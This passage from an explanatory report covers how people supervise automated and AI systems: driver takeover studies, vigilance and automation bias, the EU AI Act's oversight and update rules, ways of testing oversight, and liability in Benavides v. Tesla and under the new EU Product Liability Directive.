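Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, conclude that researchers have no generally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. Earlier studies suggested about 7 seconds. Ten seconds is often enough for a driver doing an undemanding task, but a sudden obstacle or an absorbing task may require more. Liang and colleagues found that very early requests to take over add little safety and that drivers may mistake them for false alarms. Very late requests tend to make drivers overreact. They recommend predicting how long the particular driver will need in the particular situation and adding a margin, which works only if the car can make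 that prediction.

### Evidence from real roads

Drivers do not always relax when the rules allow it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in the back of a car fitted with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road. A hidden professional drove the car in traffic jams while the assessors believed, or at least pretended, that it was driving itself. Although they were allowed to look away from the road, they generally kept watching, and some took control before the system alerted them to. But the sessions were short, and the assessors had to describe aloud what they saw, which would encourage them to keep looking. By contrast, Hua and colleagues report studies of people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat or being drunk at the wheel while a system controlled the car.

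Wang and Zhou collected a much larger sample of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, mostly with Level 2 systems. They reviewed the takeovers and excluded those where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, without waiting for the car to signal a problem.

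The danger often grew after drivers took control. Time to collision is the time two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This does not prove that the drivers made things worse, because nobody knows what the system would have done if left on. A driver's first touch of the pedal may also switch the system off before the braking is strong enough to stop the gap from shrinking. But a takeover does not end the danger, so it is a bad time for the car to withdraw all its help.

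Wang and Zhou also modelled how these drivers follow other cars when they drive themselves. Drivers were more likely to switch the system off when the car in front loomed larger than the model predicted for a human driver. They seem to compare the system's driving with how they would drive, and to step in when the two differ. If so, they will be good at catching a car that brakes late but poor at catching a fault that looks normal until the last moment, like the Royal Majesty's slow drift off its track.

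A collection of takeovers cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have. The volunteers used or installed special software to contribute their recordings, so they probably know more about these systems than most drivers.

### What helps, and by how much

The best-supported remedy for a long watch is to interrupt it. Mackworth's half-hour break fully restored performance, and much shorter breaks can also work. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which the performance of people who stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less than that of people who worked without a pause. This supports rotating operators between tasks, provided the next task is a real change and whoever takes over the watch has time to learn what is happening.

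Handing the task itself back to the person may also help. In another experiment with the flight simulation, Parasuraman's group switched one task between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. While the computer helped, the 24 participants did better at some of the remaining manual tasks, although the benefit shrank with practice. They showed no lasting loss of skill when they resumed manual control of the automated task. They were less good at supervising, and afterwards reported noticing between 25% and 50% of the small irregularities in the automation that the experimenters had asked them to look for.

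Feedback also reduces the vigilance decrement, and so does training with frequent signals, which improves later detection even when signals become rare. An operator of a reliable machine gets little of either on the job and would need simulated failures instead. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several hundred practice trials can make detection so automatic that the decline disappears. But people can only practise recognising failures that somebody has already thought of. A learned system's next failure may be unlike any before it, so this training covers only the easier part of supervising it.

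Better warnings shorten response times modestly. In one of the takeover experiments, people watching a video responded in 2.42 seconds to a visual request and in 1.95 seconds to one that combined light, sound and vibration. That difference matters at motorway speed, since a car at 130 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time, but it is small compared with the differences between drivers. Repeated practice has also shortened takeover times on real roads.

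In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that operators did better when a display showed what the automation of individual components was doing, but they could not reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures. This is discouraging because the systems that now most need supervision carry out whole procedures.

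Another approach is to hide advice that is likely to mislead. Wang, Ding and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that misled clinicians more often and estimated that withholding the AI's opinion in that range would cut automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this figure from the clinicians' existing answers, so it does not show how people would behave if the advice sometimes disappeared. Clinicians might take its absence as a sign that the scan is difficult, which could help, or they might trust the remaining advice even more.

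Cameras that monitor drivers can detect someone who is asleep or looking at a phone, and a warning from the car at least interrupts the lapse. But they can miss a driver who faces forwards while thinking about something else.

### Why the rarest failures are the hardest to catch

Few experiments use failures as rare as those of a reliable machine. Mackworth's pointer skipped on about 1% of its movements, and Parasuraman's computer missed at least one malfunction in eight, whereas Robot B fails on one trip in 1,000. Observing supervisors deal with 100 of its failures would take about 100,000 trips, and the supervisors would have to believe throughout that they were doing ordinary work. The laboratory results suggest that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, but estimates of how much worse at the rates that matter most are largely guesswork.

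A more reliable machine can cause more accidents if its supervisors' attention falls off quickly enough. Suppose a fleet of robots fails on 1,000 of a million trips and supervisors miss 20% of the failures, resulting in 200 accidents. If the designer then halves the failure rate, but supervisors relax and miss half of the remaining 500 failures, the number of accidents rises to 250.

This effect is limited because people can't miss more than all of the failures. If the designer cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, there will be at most 100 accidents even if everyone stops watching. If people miss 20% of failures at first, any improvement of more than fivefold must reduce accidents. The risky stage comes before that, when a machine fails rarely enough that people stop watching it closely but still often enough to need them. A deployer at that stage could add a warning signal like the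 one that made Robot B worth supervising, so that less depends on people's attention, though somebody would still have to check that the signal was working.

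## Designing supervision for systems that learn and change

Because people are poor at catching rare failures, supervision depends heavily on what designers and deployers do before it begins. The designer must build a system that a person can supervise, and the deployer must give that person enough training, time and authority. The EU's AI Act makes both legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems make or inform decisions about people in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and education. Others are products such as medical devices, or their safety components, already covered by the product laws listed in Annex I.

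### What the AI Act requires

The main duty is in *Article 14* of the Act (European Commission, online edition), which requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Designers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

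As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the designer must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The first ability, knowing when to intervene, depends most on predictability. Robot A's designer could give an overseer this ability with a single sentence about the marked crossing. Robot B's overseer would have the same stop button but would not know when to press it.

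Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border work. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake, so the true figure is probably between 1% and 10%.

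The European Commission's *Article 15* requires designers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and to keep its performance consistent throughout its life. An average accuracy figure is of limited use to a supervisor, since it could be 99.9% for both robots. The technical documentation required by the Act must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes and accuracy for particular groups of people. This information would help a supervisor more, provided somebody turns it into instructions a person can follow.

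Article 15 also requires designers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, and to deal with any that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, a lender's model that rejects a certain kind of applicant receives no data on whether those people would have repaid, so a mistake about them can persist indefinitely.

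When a system learns from the results its reviewer approves, it also learns from the errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer corrects half of them. The other 25 enter the training data as correct results. If the reviewer starts to trust the system more and catches fewer errors, that number grows, and the system's output agrees with the reviewer's decisions more often.

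Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the designer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed. The deployer must inform the designer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The Act places this duty to intervene on the organisation and no equivalent duty on the individual overseer. An employee who sees three strange results in one morning therefore needs a quick way to reach someone who can suspend the system.

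### When the duties begin

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write corresponding rules into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

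Systems on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a single unit was sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same model. Designers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption gives designers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. This helps supervisors because what they have learned about a system's failures stays true for longer. But the exemption also discourages designers from repairing a model that has become less accurate because its surroundings have changed.

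### Who must counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article expressly requires only the designer to make overseers aware of automation bias. The designer controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. They therefore read Article 26 as giving deployers a matching duty, because training and support for overseers should cover a risk important enough to be named in the Act. This reading makes sense because a warning in a manual will do little to help a reviewer who has 30 seconds for each case.

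Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that designers will treat the duty as a matter of giving notice. Mackworth's telephone call restored people's attention only temporarily, which suggests that a notice would achieve little. They would rather interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely, and they want technical standards to refer to the latest research on it.

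Article 14 does not mention the opposite of automation bias, which is trusting a machine too little. A designer who fears a fine for automation bias may therefore encourage overseers to overrule the system too often. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and the people whom reviewers wrongly turned down.

Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. The reviewer may have agreed with the system for good reasons. Investigators would need to review many decisions, or have an expert examine the working conditions and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

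Sometimes people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose designer treats a group's results as unfair if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer may reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. EU discrimination law, which relies less on such ratios, may lead to yet another answer.

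### Testing whether oversight works

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, recommends measures including a new AI law. The committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A reviewer who privately disagrees with the system but must justify every refusal to a manager may be independent but lack the power to act.

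Organisations can gain legally by describing their reviewers' work as meaningful. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, explains that employers can either involve people meaningfully throughout, which takes the decisions outside the special rules on automated decisions, or apply the safeguards in those rules.

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions. It defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A reviewer who carefully studies every case but never catches an error would meet neither definition. Gaube and colleagues also judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People may take over when the system reaches its limits,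 detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either would alone. Testers need to know which of these the deployer relies on, because a person may be good at taking over on request but poor at finding errors unaided.

Deployers often offer much weaker evidence. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators face a similar problem because they can see that a company has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could really overrule the system, an ability that fades when the system works well. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the studies of monitoring support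 his point.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. The first is a checklist, with which an auditor would ask whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass without its overseers ever catching a mistake. The second is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and whether they overrule the outputs they should. This tests directly whether oversight is effective, but it costs much more and requires expertise in studying people, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

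Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the results are unclear. It would be better to base the decision to run the experiment on how much harm a missed failure could do, because a dangerous system can still do well on a checklist. They leave open how often to test, and whether an update or a change of staff should require a new test.

Experiments are also harder when failures are rare. If an overseer catches all 30 failures that testers plant, the overseer could still miss up to 10% of such failures by the 3/n bound. Waiting for Robot B to produce 30 real failures would take about 30,000 trips. Planting a failure in one trip out of 20 would reduce that to 600 trips, but people detect signals better when signals are common, so the test would probably overstate how alert the overseer is on an ordinary shift. Testers can reduce this problem by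 hiding occasional planted failures in normal work over several months, as long as somebody removes each one before it does harm.

### Building a system that a person can supervise

A hospital might use a frozen model to read chest X-rays and mark the urgent ones for a radiologist. The model's designer should first set operating limits that software can check, such as adult patients, front views and two named types of X-ray machine. The software should then reject any X-ray outside those limits. If the limits are only in the manual, staff must remember them for every patient.

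No list of limits will cover everything, so the system also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A common method turns each image into a set of numbers, measures how far it lies from the images in the training data, and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. If the designer sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a hospital that takes 300 X-rays a day will get about three unnecessary flags daily. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives a new X-ray machine as an example of a change that can alter a model's inputs. After such a change, the number of flags might rise to dozens a day, which would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

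By detecting unfamiliar images, a radiologist can recognize when the evidence from testing no longer applies. The model may still read those images correctly. It can also misread images within the range of its training data, and this kind of detection does little about those failures.

When the system detects a problem, its alarm must reach the person who can act and continue until that person responds, unlike the alarm on the Royal Majesty's receiver, which chirped for one second in another room. The alarm should also include an instruction, such as "read this image without the model". Since an alarm can break, the system should send a regular signal that it is working, so that a missing signal counts as a fault.

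The designer must then decide what happens when the system stops. A delivery robot can stop safely at the kerb, but stopping in the middle of a crossing could cause the accident the operator was trying to prevent. For the X-ray model, a safe stop would return the images to the ordinary queue, which works only if someone is available to read them. If the hospital's radiologists can read only 100 of its 300 daily images unaided, stopping the model will create a backlog that grows by 200 images a day, and staff will be slow to do it. The deployer therefore has to pay for some spare capacity as part of the supervision.

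Somebody must also monitor the system for drift as the world changes around it. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to Article 15, recommends techniques such as anomaly detection for finding performance problems. Counting failures is the most direct method, but it can be slow. Robot B normally fails about 10 times in 10,000 trips. Suppose its deployer investigates whenever it fails at least 17 times in 10,000 trips. If nothing has changed, chance alone will cause an investigation about 3% of the time. If the failure rate has doubled, the deployer has a 78% chance of noticing.

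A deployer that runs 100 trips a day would need 100 days to collect this evidence, while a designer with data from 100 such deployers would need only one. This is a strong argument for making designers monitor their systems after release, as the AI Act does. One reason given in the recital in the AI Act Explorer, an online guide, is the need to address risks from systems that keep learning. The hospital may also have to wait months to learn which urgent X-rays the model missed. Until then, it can watch for signs that appear sooner, such as a change in the share of images that the model marks as urgent.

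### Why a better version can be harder to supervise

Designers often respond to drift by updating the model. The update may improve average performance but also change where failures occur, leaving the operator still watching for the old ones.

Suppose that an update to Robot A halves its failure rate. The old version failed only at the marked crossing, where its operator stopped it every time. The new version handles that crossing well but can fail anywhere. Nobody tells the operator, who keeps stopping it at the crossing. With the earlier costs of 200 euros for a stop and 100,000 euros for a failure, the results would be:

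| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without supervision, per 100,000 trips | 100 | 50 |
| Failures the operator prevents | 100 | almost none |
| Accidents | 0 | about 50 |
| Average cost per trip | €2 | about €52 |

The updated robot is twice as reliable, but the robot and its operator together are far more dangerous. Telling the operator to ignore the crossing would save only 2 euros per trip. The designer would have to add a good warning signal to make the update worthwhile, or else keep the old version.

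Before releasing an update, designers can check for new errors by comparing the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version of the X-ray model reads 960 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one reads 975. The designer may have fixed 15 errors and introduced none, or fixed 35 and introduced 20. The new model's accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case it fails on 20 images that radiologists had good reason to trust it with. If those 20 have something in common, the designer can warn the radiologists about it. If they don't, the radiologists have to be careful with every image again.

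Besides testing the accuracy of each new version, the designer should give it a number, tell operators which failures it fixes and which it introduces, and release it to a few sites first. Deployers need to be able to return to the previous version. They should also retrain their staff before the change, so that operators don't first learn about a new kind of failure from an accident.

### Approving changes in advance

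Regulators could require a full assessment of every update, but this would delay useful repairs. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The document that describes these changes is a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, it has three parts:

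1. A description of the specific changes that the designer intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including how to inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The designer of the X-ray model might plan to retrain it on images from new types of machine. The protocol would specify a fixed set of test images and the minimum share of urgent cases the new version must find. If an update follows the plan and passes its tests, the designer can release it without a new application. If it fails, the designer cannot release it under the plan, and a change the plan does not cover may need a new application.

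As enacted in 2024, Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the designer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Recital 128 applies this exemption even to a system that automatically adapts how it carries out its functions.

A designer probably cannot determine in advance what a continuously learning system will learn, but can fix which data it may learn from, which parts of its behaviour may change, and which tests it must pass before a change takes effect. A system that learns overnight and must pass those tests every morning is effectively a series of frozen systems, each lasting a day. This is much safer than a system that changes between cases, but its operator still has to deal with a new version every day.

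An approved plan can also meet its accuracy target and still leave the operator worse off. The updated Robot A would pass any test based only on its failure rate. Regulators should therefore require a second condition, such as a limit on how many cases a new version may get wrong that the old one got right. This would protect what operators have learned about the system as well as its average performance.

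Aviation has taken a more cautious approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes learning in operation. Designers can still use flight data to train the next version, but they must assess that version before it enters service. A model may therefore keep making a known mistake for months. However, pilots can train on a system that will behave by the same rules in the air, which matters a good deal because they may have only seconds to respond.

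### Loosening supervision as evidence grows

A new system has no record in use, so it makes sense to supervise it closely at first and less closely later. In a hypothetical pilot scheme, an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions after the system has issued them. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

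If the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n bound. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. If the physician reviewed all 500 and found no errors, the bound would fall to 0.6%.

These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches a share d of them, n clean cases establish only that the error rate is below about 3/(n × d). If automation bias reduces d to one half, the error rate could still be as high as 6% after 100 clean cases. To check for automation bias, the pilot could include a second physician who prescribes for some of the same patients without seeing the system's choice.

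The first 100 patients may also include no difficult cases. If one patient in 500 has a different disease that resembles acne, there is an 82% chance that the first 100 patients will include no one with such a disease, and a 37% chance that the first 500 won't either. The designers could test the system on photographs of such diseases instead of waiting for those patients. A prescription that looks right can also cause a bad reaction weeks later, so a physician cannot count it as a success on the day they approve it.

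Whether 3% is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose each approval costs 20 dollars and catches any error in the prescription. At a 3% error rate, approving every prescription is then worthwhile only if a wrong one does more than about 670 dollars' worth of harm. Many mistakes with a skin cream would do less, since the patient can stop using it. For a drug that could cause lasting injury, 100 clean cases would be far too few. The restriction to a short list of skin treatments therefore does as much as the early review to justify relaxing supervision quickly in the pilot.

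The weekly sample is instead meant to detect a later decline. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, the chance of finding an error in any one week is 18%. It would take about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The physician could find problems sooner by choosing some cases that look unusual or in which the patient has complained. Choosing the rest at random would still give a fair estimate of the error rate.

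A scheme that loosens supervision should also have a rule for tightening it. One error in the first 100 cases would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%, which might be a reason to extend the first stage. If the designer retrained the system after the 500th patient, the old version's record would no longer be enough to justify looser supervision. The physician should then go back to approving prescriptions in advance, at least for the kinds of patient that the update affects.

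## How liability is divided between operators and designers

Even well-designed supervision sometimes fails, and a court may then have to decide who pays for the harm. Unpredictability can excuse an operator who had no reason to expect the failure. But an operator who knew that the system was erratic may be at fault for relying on it, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure.

Robot B fails on one trip in 1,000 without any pattern, so its operator is not at fault for an ordinary failure. Suppose that one morning the robot swerves off the pavement on three of its first 20 trips. At its usual failure rate, the chance of this is about one in a million, so something has almost certainly changed. The operator still can't tell whether the next trip will go wrong, but knows enough to stop sending the robot out. If the operator sends it out again and it hits someone, the operator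 is at fault for that decision, even if no one could have braked in time.

Designers can also be liable for an accident that nobody imagined in detail if it was of a foreseeable kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody expected an explosion.

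The operator's carelessness can also be foreseeable. Experiments since the 1940s have shown that people are poor at watching reliable machines, so a designer whose system needs constant attention can expect some operators' attention to lapse. Lawyers call this foreseeable misuse. Designers therefore can't answer every claim by blaming the operator, but they can't guard against all carelessness either. In 2025, a Florida jury had to decide how much carelessness Tesla should have guarded against.

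### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with the 100-mile drive he made two or three times a week between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys. On the night of 25 April 2019, he was using the car's Level 2 system, Autopilot, on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. The cruise control kept to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Just over a minute before the crash, the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

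Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It neither sounded an alert nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds, or about 46 metres, before the impact, with only a visual alert. Had McGee been looking up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away.

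McGee understood his duty to supervise the car but was wrong about what would happen if he neglected it. He knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he was responsible for driving it safely. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. He had not read the owner's manual.

McGee had often neglected his duty to supervise Autopilot. When a driver ignored three warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot shut down for the rest of the trip. McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts" in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and restarted Autopilot, on average two and a half minutes after the strikeout. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla's system recorded all this, but Tesla did not give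 him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

### The case against Tesla

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. One of their main arguments was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside its operating limits. Tesla wrote in the manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. After the fatal crash of May 2016, the NTSB had recommended that designers restrict each such system to the conditions it was built for. By 2019, at least two other manufacturers had restricted theirs.

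The plaintiffs' other main argument was that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and a strikeout kept a driver like McGee from using Autopilot for only a few minutes. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore argued that a one-week suspension would either have kept Autopilot switched off that night or made McGee more careful beforehand. Tesla called this speculation, although it has since introduced such a suspension.

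In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims about design and warnings to go to a jury. Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. McGee's negligence did not rule out Tesla's liability, because an accident can have several legal causes and there was evidence that Autopilot's design had made him complacent. She dismissed two other claims, one because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the other because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

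On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida instead considered whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and found that reasonable people could disagree. One reason was Tesla's own survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If buyers elsewhere were similar, about 7,000 of every 100,000 cars sold would go to people who believed this.

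The messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Judge Bloom treated them as instructions, not adequate warnings. The manual mentioned both. McGee had not read it, which would normally have defeated a claim about its warnings, but the plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, testified that the electronic manual was hard to access. The jury had to decide whether that was Tesla's fault.

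### Tesla's defence

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee, who was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator while he felt around for his phone. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have crashed in the same way without Autopilot, and that people in ordinary cars also run that stop sign. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

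These arguments are strong against the claim that the car should have braked by itself, but weaker against the claims about operating limits and driver monitoring, because those concern decisions Tesla made long before the last five seconds. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on Card Sound Road, McGee would have had to steer. He might still have reached for the phone, but most drivers know they can't look down for long while steering by hand without drifting out of the lane.

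Tesla also warned that such verdicts will discourage safety features, since any feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. If a feature prevents ten serious crashes and causes two, a designer who must pay for the two and earns nothing for the ten may withdraw it, and there will be eight more crashes. This is a good argument against holding designers liable merely for offering the feature. But the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict Autopilot, not withdraw it. If a restricted feature would still prevent the ten crashes and cause only one, liability for omitting the restriction gives the designer a reason to add it.

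The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Standard practice is useful evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole industry can be too lax. Judge Learned Hand made this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which held tug owners liable for not having working radios even though most tug companies did not supply them.

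### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury attributed 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. Tesla had to pay its share of the compensation and all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

| | Jury's award | Amount Tesla must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
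| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Punitive damages make up more than 80% of what it owes, and they depend heavily on what it knew. Florida allows them against a car maker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided a few months before the trial, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court found that the features were state of the art and that the record did not show Tesla knew or should have known they were likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Judge Bloom thought her case was different because the plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted Autopilot,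 as other manufacturers had restricted their systems. Tesla replied that the two records were essentially the same, and that the evidence of its knowledge had been discredited at trial.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

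Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no greater than the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

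Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be reckless even if someone else contributed more to the accident, and whether Tesla was reckless depends on its own knowledge and choices.

Tesla had won an earlier trial in California in 2023, over a crash that killed Micah Lee, the driver of a Model 3. The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot had malfunctioned and steered the car off a highway. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. The jury found no manufacturing defect. Those plaintiffs had to prove that the machine did something wrong at a particular moment, whereas much of Benavides was about how Tesla should have expected people to behave. Marquette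 University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes this as the old product liability question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, injured people will soon find it easier to claim against designers. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a directive from 1985, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that enter the market after that date, and it treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, the damage and a causal link between them.

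A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which under the directive's recitals includes some misuse, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration. A designer therefore can't assume that the operator will always pay attention. If a product can keep learning after it is sold, courts must also consider how that affects it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

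Suppose a delivery robot stops at every crossing when it is new, but learns over six months to save time by rolling through. Under the 1985 directive, its designer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects due to software still under the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can update. A manufacturer that does not supply a necessary security or safety update can also be liable if the robot becomes unsafe as a result.

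That liability does not cover harm caused by the owner's failure to install an update. But as the example of Robot A showed, an update can make a robot more reliable but harder to supervise, so a deployer may have good reason to keep the version its operators know. If that version then injures someone, the manufacturer can blame the deployer for refusing the update.

Unpredictability may still help a designer, because manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere at the time. For products they still control, this includes knowledge gained after the sale. The designer of the robot might argue that nobody could have known it would learn to roll through crossings. The victim could reply that everyone knew it might learn something dangerous, and that the defect was the lack of any limit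 on what it could learn. The victim's argument is better, because otherwise designers of the least predictable systems would have the best defence. Member states may abolish this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

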